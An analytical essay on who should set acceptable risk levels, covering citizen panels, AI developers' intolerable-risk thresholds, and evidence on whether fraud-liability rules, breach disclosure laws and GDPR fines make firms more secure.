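The public can be involved without asking everyone about everything, which Fischhoff considers unworkable. People don't have time to study every technology that affects them, and many effects are indirect. For example, a government plant that spends less on safety may allow lower taxes, including for its neighbours. People could also exploit a veto. If each of the 100 households beside the landfill could block the site, together they could demand almost the entire £500,000 benefit, or nearly £5,000 each, although £2,000 each would cover their losses.

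Fischhoff would instead gather a small, representative group of citizens and give them time to reach considered views, much as a jury does. The group would set general rules about which trade-offs are acceptable, and specialists would apply them to particular technologies. The rules would reflect the values of people with "reasonable" attitudes to risk. That standard might exclude someone who would rather risk malnutrition than eat food with tiny traces of pesticide, and someone who routinely ignores free ways to be safer. The agency running the process would need to justify whom it excluded, since it could otherwise dismiss inconvenient opinions as unreasonable.

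The main practical objection is that people's answers depend on how the question is worded. Fischhoff and colleagues acknowledged this in the 1980 guide, especially for unfamiliar problems on which people have no settled view. People also struggle to tell a risk of one in 10 million from one 100 times larger, according to *Risk Within Reason*, and even scientists may not appreciate the difference. If all 60 million people in a country ran the risk each year, the smaller one would kill six people a year and the larger one 600. Stating the risk as deaths makes the difference clearer, but that wording could also affect people's answers.

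Fischhoff replies that the answers need only be precise enough to settle the decision. The hospital's extra dose check costs £10 million for each death it prevents. If a panel's answers ranged from £2 million to £5 million per death prevented, depending on the wording of the question, the hospital could decline the check. If they ranged from £12 million to £20 million, the hospital should buy it. The wording could change the decision only if the range included £10 million, and the organisers would then know that they needed a longer discussion. This is a good defence of careful panels, but not of quick opinion polls, which give people little chance to notice that their answers conflict.

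### Public limits and secret defences

A full explanation of the risk could also help an attacker, so a panel cannot publish a list of the hospital's weak points and invite comments. Fischhoff's division between general rules and their technical application offers a way around this problem. The hospital could publish its limit of one fatal overdose in 10,000 years and the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, but keep its network plans and alarm settings secret. An independent inspector with confidential access could then report whether the hospital met the limit.

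But technical staff would still make choices that affect the public. If the hospital's engineers left the maintenance link out of their definition of the system, they could report that the system met the limit while an attacker had an easy way in. The 1980 guide warns that people often cannot separate facts from values cleanly, even when they try. As well as setting the limit, a panel should therefore decide which harms count, whose losses to include, and how cautious the experts must be when the evidence is poor. Members could hear sensitive evidence in private, as juries sometimes do, though everyone else would then have to trust them.

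Publishing the limit can also help attackers. A hospital that announces it can stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service gives that service useful information. But patients cannot consent to a risk they don't know about, and a capable attacker may be able to discover the limit anyway.

### Who has a say over AI thresholds

AI companies have accepted a weak version of the principle that outsiders should help set the limit. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers committed to publish safety frameworks and define thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors" (Newman, Raman and colleagues, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, 2025). Input falls well short of consent, because a company can listen to advisers and still choose the threshold it already wanted. The trusted actors also need not include the people at risk.

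Newman and colleagues, who work on AI security at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough when the danger extends to everyone. Food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety. In March 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had crossed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but objected that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

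Their own proposal, which they set out in a Berkeley white paper, defines an intolerable-risk threshold as the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- models acting autonomously
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxic content
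- discrimination
- social and economic disruption

By their account, the companies' thresholds concentrated on cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves without human oversight. The longer list shows that which harms are counted depends heavily on who defines the problem. A threshold for biological weapons would not cover the harm to a person who loses a job or a loan because of an AI system.

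The Berkeley proposal also calls for a safety margin to allow for uncertainty. If evaluators thought a model became dangerous at a test score of 80, but the test could understate its ability by 20 points, the developer would have to act at 60. A wider margin would prevent more dangerous releases but delay more harmless ones, so its size is partly a value judgement. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics, standards bodies and civil society groups to help make such judgements as well as check compliance. They do not count cross-industry initiatives as independent, because leading developers fund them almost entirely.

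This would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient threshold, but the people at risk would still not have consented. Fischhoff cautions that advocates, elected representatives and experts are imperfect substitutes for ordinary citizens, since each may report what they would like the public to want. A citizens' panel could help by deciding which harms to include and what benefits would justify a given risk, before specialists turned its answers into tests. But a panel drawn from one country could not consent for people elsewhere, and an AI-assisted biological attack could reach people in countries the panel did not represent.

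## Whether moving losses onto firms makes them more secure: evidence from payment fraud

Payments are the best place to check whether firms protect people better when they bear the losses. A law or card network rule usually states who pays when a thief empties an account, and the rule sometimes changes on a known date, so researchers can compare fraud before and after the change.

### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

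The oldest evidence concerns cash withdrawals that customers said they had not made. In the United States, a court accepted a customer's word over that of her bank's experts. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* contrasts this with Britain, where banks denied that their systems were ever at fault and told complaining customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

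These denials also hid thefts by the banks' own staff. An employee who steals a customer's card and PIN tends to use a machine near the customer's home, and English banks treated a withdrawal there as a sign that the customer had been careless. The banks kept no central record of complaints, so they could not study patterns of fraud, and dishonest employees knew they would probably get away with it. In June 1992 a Treasury minister claimed that errors affected at most two of the three million daily withdrawals. A lawsuit by hundreds of customers pushed the official figure up to 1 in 34,000. Anderson's guess was 1 in 10,000, which would give someone who withdrew cash every week for 50 years about a one-in-four chance of a problem.

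According to Anderson, the American rule encouraged banks to develop encryption and install cameras, and false claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year. But bearing the losses did not make every bank careful. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, and by late 1990 only 300 of these processing centres had installed the locked devices that hide PINs from a bank's own programmers.

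The comparison is weak evidence because it rests on how the banks behaved, not on fraud rates counted the same way in both countries, and because Anderson was advising the customers who were suing. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that a bank that can blame its customers has less reason to look for its own faults. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson goes further, arguing that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk.

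### The American switch to chip cards

A chip card creates a new code for each purchase, so a thief who copies the card's magnetic stripe cannot make a working duplicate of the chip. To encourage the use of chips, the American card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that from October 2015 a shop without a chip terminal would bear the loss from fraud on a chip card. The bank that issued the card had previously borne this loss, and would still bear it if both the bank and the shop had adopted chips or if neither had.

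Shops and banks did adopt it. Purchases made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from less than 5% of in-person card transactions in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, calculated how fraud losses on the debit cards changed. The table gives her results in cents lost per $100 spent in person.

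| Type of fraud | PIN-based networks, 2015 | PIN-based networks, 2021 | Visa, Mastercard and similar, 2015 | Visa, Mastercard and similar, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 3.2 | 1.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Counterfeit fraud fell by almost half on the networks that traditionally ask for a PIN but did not fall on the others, although liability for the losses had shifted in the same way on both. Thieves may have got round the chip by damaging it, since a terminal may then read the magnetic stripe instead. Visa, Mastercard and similar networks also relied on signatures, and stopped requiring them in 2018, so anyone who found a card could use it. In Australia and France, which use chips with PINs, counterfeit fraud cost about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

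By 2021, fraud on the signature-based networks was costing shops 7.9 cents per $100, issuing banks 4.3 cents and cardholders 2.5 cents. These three groups bear essentially all the losses, but the networks decide whether a purchase needs a PIN. The liability shift therefore gave shops a strong reason to buy terminals, but the networks had no direct reason to require PINs.

Fraud might have risen further without the chips. According to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018), fraudulent debit card payments rose from 13.7 million in 2012 to 28.7 million in 2015, before the shift could have had much effect. The rule applied across the country at once, so there is no group of unaffected shops to use as a comparison in judging whether that rise would have continued.

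Thieves who could no longer use fake cards in shops might also have moved online, where the chip gives no protection. The evidence is mixed. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas report that the overall rate of online card fraud rose after the shift. In their own data, merchants' online losses fell, but probably only because the data included too few purchases on signature-based networks. A second briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2025) found no significant rise in the online fraud rate for debit cards just after 2015. It suggests that thieves had little reason to move because they could still defraud shops.

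### Britain's refund rule

Britain has since tried moving losses onto firms when customers make the payment themselves. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send money, perhaps by posing as their bank or by selling goods that do not exist. People in Britain lost £460 million this way in 2023.

Many large banks had followed a voluntary refund code since 2019. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The code generally put the cost on the firm that sent the money. The firm that received the money usually paid nothing, even though it had provided the account used by the fraudster or an accomplice, known as a "mule".

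On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory for scams over Faster Payments, the system that British banks use for near-instant transfers. The Bank of England introduced similar rules for CHAPS, which handles large payments. A claim works like this:

1. The victim reports the scam to the sending firm, which must notify the receiving firm within two hours.
2. The sending firm decides whether the claim is eligible. It normally has five business days to refund the victim, or up to 35 if it needs more information.
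3. The receiving firm pays the sending firm half of the refund.

The compulsory refund is capped at £85,000 per claim, which covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full. The sending firm may deduct up to £100. It can refuse a victim who was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a clear warning or waiting more than 13 months after the last payment to report the scam. Neither the deduction nor the negligence exception applies to people whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or transfers to another account the victim controls.

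The next table shows who would pay for an eligible £10,000 scam, ignoring the £100 deduction.

| Who pays | Before, if the sender followed the code | Before, if it did not | Since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending firm | £10,000 | Usually nothing | £5,000 |
| Receiving firm | Nothing | Nothing | £5,000 |
| Victim | Nothing | Usually £10,000 | Nothing |

The rule halved the cost to a bank of each scam its customers fell for, if it already refunded them. Suppose such a bank could spend £60,000 on a check that would prevent £100,000 of refunds. Under the code, the check would have left the bank £40,000 better off. Under the rule, the bank would save only £50,000 in refunds and so lose £10,000 by buying the check. The rule gave these banks a new reason to stop fraudsters from opening accounts with them, but it weakened their financial reason to stop their own customers from paying fraudsters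 at other banks.

### The first year

The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the effects. Its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) draws on a survey, 25 interviews and monthly data from 23 firms, which handle 95% of Faster Payments. It compares April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025. It treats the months between as a transition, because firms had known the final rules since December 2023 and may have prepared early.

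Victims can take months to discover a scam, so figures for recent months always understate fraud. Frontier Economics therefore sorted scams by the date of the payment and counted only those that victims reported within six months. It then used a regression to adjust for the rise in fraud each summer. The estimated value of fraud was £6.1 million a month lower after the rule began, a fall of about 21%, or £73 million a year. Moving the start of the transition three months earlier or later gives a monthly fall of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million.

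The number of scam payments fell less steadily. It averaged 39,600 a month before the rule and 34,700 after it, but in June 2025 it reached 44,600, above the 2023 peak. Most of the later rise came from small scams, such as fake online sales. Some firms also said fraudsters were telling victims to split large payments into smaller ones to avoid setting off alarms.

After refunds became compulsory, firms refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%. The average share refunded rose from 64% to 73% at firms that had followed the code, and from 16% to 35% at the others. Victims still bear about a third of losses, largely because many scams fall outside the rule. The regulator's figure of 97% covers only claims within the rule's scope. Firms also apply the exceptions very differently. One rejected more than a quarter of its claims because the victim had not been careful enough, while others never used that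 exception.

Some firms had feared that customers would become careless or invent scams. Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had generally become less careful, and only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed. Confirmed false claims made up 0.5% of claims by value. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but the increase came from a few firms. Firms often lack the evidence to reject a claim they doubt.

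### Why the worst firms improved most

Before the rule, the firms with the worst records received 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to the payments they handled, as those with the best. The five worst receiving firms then cut their fraud rates by 52% to 94%. The five best cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no progress. Sending firms followed a similar pattern, with the five worst cutting their rates by 43% to 88% and the five best ranging from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

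One would expect this if firms were responding to the cost of refunds. A firm that receives a lot of fraud now owes a lot in refunds, and it has probably not yet tried the cheaper ways to reduce that fraud. One firm outside the code told Frontier Economics that its yearly losses could have risen from a small sum to "15, 20 million". Its chief executive led a review, and the firm began to hold suspicious payments for investigation and to monitor incoming money more closely. Its losses were about 50% below the forecast. The firm called its financial exposure "the main driver behind the investment", which is fairly persuasive because it is an unflattering thing for a bank to admit.

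Banks that had followed the code described smaller changes. One said it had already planned most of its work on protecting customers from sending money to fraudsters, but that the equal split strengthened the case for finding mule accounts.

Chance is another possible explanation for the pattern. Suppose two firms each receive £200 of fraud per £1 million of payments in a normal year, but by chance one receives £300 in 2023 and the other £100. If both then return to normal, the firm that looked worst will seem to have cut fraud by a third, and the one that looked best will seem to have let it double. This could account for some of the difference between firms, particularly small ones, but it is unlikely to explain why all five of the worst receiving firms cut their rates by more than half.

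The regulator also tried publicity. Since October 2023 it has published fraud and refund figures for the 14 largest banking groups, and it names smaller firms that receive a lot of fraud. Most firms told Frontier Economics that they used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, not as a reason to invest. A few smaller firms worried about bad press or attention from supervisors. One person in the industry said that nobody wants to be on the list, but "the primary driver was always going to be the regulation." Account-switching data gave no clear sign that customers left the firms with poor results, and the figures for 2024 were not published until February 2026. Most firms lose money as soon as they refund a customer, but they lose little from a poor ranking unless customers act on it.

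### How much of the fall the rule caused

When it published the evaluation, the Payment Systems Regulator attributed the whole £73 million fall to its policy. Frontier Economics says only that the rule drove the fall "at least partially". The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group, and other measures arrived at about the same time. From 30 October 2024, a new law gave firms more time to hold suspicious payments, and more firms had to check that the name on an account matched the one the payer had typed. But fraud might have grown without the rule, as people made more payments online and criminals used AI to deceive them, in which case the rule's effect would be larger than £73 million.

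The evaluation also covers only one year and largely misses investment scams. Evidence from Refundee, a company that handles victims' claims, suggests that victims take about 18 months on average to report these scams. Frontier Economics estimates that fraud fell by another £18 million if scams that take longer to report declined as much as the rest. It considers this plausible because such scams tend to be large, giving firms a strong incentive to prevent them. But the 13-month limit weakens that incentive, since a firm can refuse to refund a victim who takes 18 months to notice.

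UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that personal losses over Faster Payments rose by 20%, from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025. This seems to contradict the evaluation, but UK Finance counts a scam when the firm closes the claim. If someone sent £50,000 to a fake investment scheme in March 2024 and the bank closed the claim in September 2025, UK Finance would count the loss in 2025, while Frontier Economics would place it before the rule began.

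The difference in dates may not explain everything. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total was still 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. When Frontier Economics sorted its own data by the date of the claim, it found a 20% rise over the same period, although it had to assume that the last three months of 2025 matched the three before. Victims report most scams within six months, so fraud may have started rising again towards the end of the evaluation or soon after it. The high number of payments in June 2025 also suggests this.

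Some fraud probably also moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses on payments abroad were steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million in 2025. Scams using transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule also excludes, rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already rising before the rule took effect and have fallen slightly since. Most people whom Frontier Economics interviewed believed that criminals had changed tactics.

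### Costs, delays and the source of the scams

Firms paid the same total in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, of which £31 million to £42 million went on detecting and preventing fraud. These figures are rough because, when a firm could not say how much of a cost came from the rule, Frontier Economics assumed that between 50% and 80% of it did.

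A refund moves a loss from the victim to a firm without removing it, so the country as a whole benefits only from the fall in fraud.

| Yearly effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fall in fraud that victims reported within six months | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Similar fall in scams that victims report later, if it happened | +18 |
| Rise in scams using payments abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
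| **Net benefit with both** | **−4 to +8** |

Frontier Economics still concludes that the benefits probably exceed the costs, because fraud would otherwise have grown. That is reasonable, but the result depends on how much fraud would have grown, which nobody can measure. The totals also omit the distress that victims avoid, which can be considerable even for people who get their money back.

They also leave out inconvenience to honest customers. Firms added warnings, questions and delays, mostly for payments that looked risky, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another began to require a card reader for first-time payments to merchants through Open Banking, which lets customers pay a shop directly from their bank account. A payments company reported that the share of customers who completed such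 payments then fell by about 10 percentage points. The number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the rule's first year, so there is no sign of broad harm, but firms did not supply comparable figures for how many genuine payments they delayed. The regulator had predicted that delays and extra checks would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that from the main estimate of £17 million to £29 million gives a range from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million.

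The prospect of paying refunds led firms to spend more on prevention, so banks and payment firms are partly wrong to object that a refund does not prevent a crime. The criminal still usually keeps the money, since sending firms recover only 16% of the value of eligible claims. The objection is stronger where a bank has little chance of spotting the scam. A £40 payment for trainers that do not exist looks like any other purchase, and one firm described prevention in such cases as "almost non-existent".

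The website that carried the advertisement may be better able to stop that scam. Online platforms are the source of 69% of APP scams and 30% of the money lost, while calls and texts account for another 12% and 31%. The refund rule puts no cost on technology or telecoms companies. The regulator said in July 2026 that they must do more, and promised to publish data by the end of the year on which platforms fraudsters use. If these companies respond as the banks did to their own rankings, publishing the data will have little effect unless they also have to pay.

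## Whether fines and breach disclosure laws reduce breaches

Researchers have no complete count of breaches, because a company may never discover that someone has copied its customer list, and if it does, it may prefer to keep quiet. Researchers therefore have to rely on the breaches companies report, the identity theft victims report, the stolen data criminals trade, or the money companies spend on security.

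Reported breaches are the hardest of these to interpret, because a disclosure law changes what companies report. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and the public hears about 40 of them. A new law leads companies to improve their security, and breaches fall to 80 a year. It also leads companies to disclose half of their breaches, so the public still hears about 40 and the law seems to have achieved nothing. If companies disclosed 60%, the public would hear about 48, and the law would seem to have increased breaches.

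### Disclosure laws in the United States

In 2003 California became the first state to make companies tell people when a breach exposed their data. By 2018 every state had a similar law. Legislators hoped that people who received a warning would watch their accounts or block new loans in their name, and that companies would improve their security to avoid sending warnings. Either response should reduce identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone else's details to spend or borrow money. The states passed their laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that already had a law with states that did not.

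In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) concluded that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used reports that consumers sent to the US Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, grouped by state and six-month period. They accounted for national trends, lasting differences between states, unemployment, income and other kinds of fraud. States with more identity theft had not passed their laws any sooner, so the fall is unlikely to be only the worst-hit states returning to normal.

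In an early draft, Romanosky and colleagues found that breach notification laws had no statistically significant effect on identity theft, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. In a later draft, they estimated a 5.7% reduction.

In *More Than a Suspect*, Bisogni and Asghari (2020) used FTC reports for 2005 to 2017 and a different statistical model to estimate that a disclosure law reduced identity theft by 2.5%. The plausible range ran from a fall of about 5.5% to a rise of about 0.5%, so the true effect could be zero. The figure may be smaller because national companies had already adopted disclosure everywhere. By 2008, states with 84% of US firms had these laws, so a state that acted later may have changed little.

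The FTC figures also include identity theft that began with a stolen wallet or a letter taken from a mailbox. Bisogni and Asghari cite a survey that attributes only 11% of cases to breaches. If the whole 2.5% fall came from breach cases, identity theft from breaches would have fallen by about 23%. But the FTC reports cannot show which cases disappeared.

State laws also differ in what they require. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effect of each provision separately. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it. He chose the weights so that the mix matched the state's rate of identity theft before adoption.

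| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| State's first disclosure law | −5.6% |
| Company must also tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must warn people by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Company must also tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Duty also covers encrypted data | About −10% |
| Victims may sue | −3.4% |
| Company must disclose even low-risk breaches | About +5% |

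Kesari attributes the larger effects to regulators and credit agencies having more expertise and resources than an ordinary consumer. The benefit may come from what officials do with the information, since Bisogni and Asghari found that publishing companies' notices had no clear effect on identity theft. The rise in the last row fits a common worry that people who receive too many warnings will ignore them.

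That rise may also reflect more reporting. Kesari counts reports of identity theft, and a warning letter may lead someone to notice and report a theft they would otherwise have missed. If so, disclosure laws prevent more identity theft than any of these estimates suggest.

Identity theft can fall without companies suffering fewer breaches, since victims may protect themselves better. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) tried to measure breaches directly, using a non-profit's public database. They found no significant change in the number of breaches or exposed records between 2005 and 2019. Identity theft fell in the early years, but they found no lasting effect over the full period.

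Vaaler and Greenwood describe these results as precise, which seems too strong. Their estimate for the number of breaches implies a 95% range from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 21%, so they could easily have missed a 10% fall. Their database also depends on disclosure, so it may have grown more complete as the laws spread. Bisogni and Asghari found that reported breaches rose by 28% when a state's attorney general published the notices. The evidence neither shows nor rules out that the laws made companies safer.

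Disclosure laws were supposed to make companies improve their security mainly through fear of losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied a large breach at a US retailer and found no evidence that its revenue fell. A study of one retailer isn't conclusive, but it makes it more likely that disclosure laws reduce identity theft by helping people protect themselves rather than by frightening companies into better security.

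### How CNIL arrived at €1.4 billion

The GDPR also requires companies to warn people when a breach puts them at high risk. CNIL used the American results to estimate that this duty had saved the European Union between €585 million and €1.4 billion. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the average loss of money and time for four kinds of identity theft from a survey of 6,394 people in six European countries.
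2. Multiply by the number of adult internet users and by an 8% chance of being a victim. CNIL's results imply direct losses of about €16 billion.
3. Assume that warnings reduced those losses by 2.5% or 6.1%, the two American estimates. This gives savings of €405 million or €988 million.
4. Add the sales that companies lose when victims shop online less, which raises the totals to €585 million and €1.4 billion.

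The fourth step depends heavily on a guess about how long the cost to business lasts. Researchers had followed victims for 18 weeks and estimated this cost at €2.06 a week for each victim. CNIL assumed that it then shrank by 0.5% or 1% a week, so it would last for years and total between €206 and €412 per victim. If victims instead returned to normal after 18 weeks, the cost would be about €37 each, and CNIL's totals would fall to roughly €430 million and €1.04 billion.

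The third step has a larger problem, because CNIL applied the 6.1% fall to all identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues describe it as a fall in identity theft that results from breaches, which they put at no more than 35% of known cases. If that description is right, total identity theft fell by about 2%, and CNIL's upper figure should be about €500 million. The lower figure could be zero, because Bisogni and Asghari's range includes the possibility of no effect.

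CNIL's estimate projects American results onto European losses, so it is not evidence that the GDPR reduced identity theft. It also does not include any effect from fines. CNIL regards the estimate as a probable minimum because it excludes other crimes and any benefit from the GDPR's security rules, and this may be right.

According to CNIL, companies receive 82% of the savings from breach warnings, but not necessarily the companies that leaked the data. A victim's bank may refund the stolen money, and other shops may lose the victim's business. The company that sends the warning therefore pays for a benefit that goes largely to others.

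### Stolen data after the GDPR

Frailey (2024), in *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, counted the stolen data criminals had for sale instead of relying on companies' reports. The security company SpyCloud collects packages of this data from online black markets. A typical package might contain a website's list of email addresses and passwords. Frailey identified where each package came from, then counted the packages and records for each country in every quarter from January 2017 to November 2023.

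Frailey used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places a law covers with the change elsewhere. Suppose criminals offered ten packages a quarter from each of two countries before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and later offered six from the country it covers and 15 from the other. If the covered country would also have reached 15 without the GDPR, the law reduced its number by 60%, even though the count fell by only 40%, from ten to six.

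Frailey estimated that the number of packages from regulated countries fell by about 60%, with a fall of 54% in the first year and 61% after that. The estimate was still 48% when Frailey ended the comparison before the pandemic. But the number of stolen records on the market showed no statistically significant change.

The remaining packages were nearly 70% larger in the long run, but that explains only part of the puzzle. A country that had 100 packages of 100,000 records each would now have 40 packages of 170,000, or 6.8 million records instead of 10 million, which is still about a third fewer.

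A few enormous packages probably explain the rest. Frailey's 70% describes a typical package, but the largest in the data had more than 700 million records, so a handful like it can determine the total. A total this volatile could also hide a real fall. Frailey did find a large fall in records with some other statistical models, but rejected that result because those models are unreliable when most countries have no packages in most quarters. The number of stolen records may therefore have fallen, although nobody has shown that it did.

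Frailey argues that attackers choose targets whose data is worth more than the cost of getting in. The GDPR's security duties probably raised that cost most at organisations with little protection and little data. Large data collections already had better protection and remained valuable enough to attack. Similarly, in Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker who pursued the online shop's $200,000 prize until the chance of success fell to 4.9% would give up on a $20,000 prize at 39%, so it takes much less security to deter an attack on the smaller prize.

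A British survey that Frailey cites fits this account. Organisations with fewer than 50 employees accounted for 95% of reported breaches in 2017 but 48% in 2022, while the share at organisations with at least 250 employees rose from less than 1% to about 24%. These are shares, so we can't tell from them how many breaches small organisations had. Together with the package data, they suggest that the GDPR helped people most when smaller organisations held their details, and people whose details are in very large databases may be no safer.

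A fall in the number of stolen data packages for sale is better evidence of fewer thefts than any count of reported breaches, because companies cannot hide a package that is already on sale. Counting packages still misses data that thieves keep for themselves and data that stays private because the victim paid a ransom, which a company has an extra reason to do if it fears a fine.

Attackers may also have switched to targets in countries outside the GDPR, which would exaggerate the effect. If each country started with ten stolen packages and two of the thefts moved from the regulated country to the other, the counts would become 8 and 12. The method would report a fall of a third, although the total stolen had not changed.

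### American reports and British hiring

The GDPR applies to American companies that handle the data of people in the European Union. *Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) compared US companies exposed to the law with unexposed ones. The sample had 1,013 companies, according to the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works. The unexposed companies were in healthcare, banking and insurance, which already had stricter data protection rules. After enforcement began, the exposed companies increased their investment and became less likely to report a breach. This amounted to about ten fewer breaches a year and up to 34 million fewer leaked records.

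The fall in reported breaches could mean that there were fewer breaches or only that companies disclosed fewer of them. American disclosure laws applied throughout, so companies had no new legal freedom to stay silent, but the prospect of a European fine gave them more reason to do so. Motoki and Pinto find that the fall was mainly in breaches caused by hacking and malware. That makes a real improvement more plausible, because companies that had only become more secretive would probably also have reported fewer lost laptops and employee errors.

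The comparison group is a weakness. If criminals shifted to attacking hospitals after 2018 for reasons unrelated to the GDPR, reported healthcare breaches would have risen, and the companies exposed to the GDPR would have looked better by comparison even if they had changed nothing. With only ten breaches a year, a few unusual cases could also affect the result.

Motoki and Pinto also examined share prices around 62 breach announcements. After GDPR enforcement began, share prices fell by up to 5.3% more at breached companies with stricter duties than at other breached companies. Motoki and Pinto think investors were anticipating fines and legal costs. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the GDPR made breaches more expensive for companies' owners, as fines are meant to do.

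*(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2022), an Oxford study, looked at hiring instead of breaches. It used more than 5,000 actions by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, to measure each industry's exposure to enforcement, and then examined two legal changes. From 2015, the ICO no longer had to prove substantial damage and distress before imposing a fine, so it could fine more often. In 2018, a new law greatly increased the maximum fine.

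Both changes led companies to hire more people with security skills. The higher maximum had a substantially stronger effect, but its effect varied more with a company's age, cash and technology. But enforcement also reduced the rate at which new firms entered an industry by up to 1.4 percentage points and raised the rate at which firms left by up to 0.9 points.

Hiring reduces breaches only if the new staff do useful work, and some may have spent their time documenting compliance. The effect may also be temporary. CNIL cites survey figures showing that the share of French companies that had updated their security procedures in the past year rose from 14.2% in 2015 to 18.3% in 2019, then fell to 12.1% by 2022. This looks more like a burst of preparation for the GDPR than a permanent change.

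### The fines companies face

European regulators imposed GDPR fines of about €1.2 billion in 2025, much the same as in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026). The total since 2018 had reached €7.1 billion by January 2026.

These totals greatly overstate the pressure to prevent breaches. The largest fine of 2025, €530 million or about 44% of that year's total, was against a social media company for sending personal data outside Europe. The largest ever, Meta's €1.2 billion in 2023, was also for data transfers. Together these two fines make up almost a quarter of the total fined since 2018, and better protection against hackers would not have prevented either.

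Regulators also fine companies for poor security, but the final fine can differ greatly from the amount first announced. In July 2019 the ICO said it intended to fine British Airways and the hotel company Marriott for failures that exposed customers' data. Both companies contested the amounts.

| Company | Fine announced in 2019 | Final fine in 2020 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | £183.4 million | £20 million | 89% |
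| Marriott | £99.2 million | £18.4 million | 81% |

The ICO took £4 million off each fine because of the pandemic, which explains only a small part of the difference. A company that expects to pay only the final amount has much less reason to spend on security. A $2 million fine after every breach would raise the online shop's security budget from $216,000 to $347,000. If the shop expected the regulator to cut that fine by 89%, it would spend only $233,000 and accept a 15% chance of a breach.

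A recent Swedish fine was small when first imposed, at SEK 1.8 million. It went to Miljödata, which supplies software that municipalities and businesses use to manage sick leave and rehabilitation. Attackers broke into its systems in August 2025, and the company says about 2.2 million people were affected. The regulator found that, a week before the attack, Miljödata had installed an outdated component with a critical flaw that the component's supplier had publicised more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings*). It also found that the company had no automatic monitoring for intruders, who moved between servers for three days before anyone noticed.

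The fine of SEK 1.8 million comes to about SEK 0.8 per person affected. If every such failure led to a fine, that amount might still make the precautions worth buying for a company the size of Miljödata. But a company that expects to be caught one time in ten would treat the fine as SEK 180,000, which may well be less than the cost of a year of round-the-clock monitoring.

Miljödata introduced such monitoring after the attack, before it knew what it would have to pay, so the attack is more likely than the fine to have prompted the improvement. The fine could still influence other software suppliers that read about the case, but the small amount may also reassure them.

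France's data protection regulator, CNIL, made cybersecurity its top priority in 2026, with record fines and targeted inspections, according to *Cybersécurité : la CNIL est passée à la vitesse supérieure*, a LeMagIT article presenting the law firm Taylor Wessing's analysis. CNIL keeps penalizing the same avoidable failures. That could mean other companies learned little from earlier fines, or only that inspectors are now finding old problems.

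CNIL also orders companies to correct a failure and charges them for delay. This may work better than a single fine, because the company saves money by correcting the failure. Suppose the regulator ordered the online shop to buy the physical login keys, which would cost $18,000 a year more than they saved. At $1,000 a day, 18 days of penalties would equal what the shop saved in a year by refusing.

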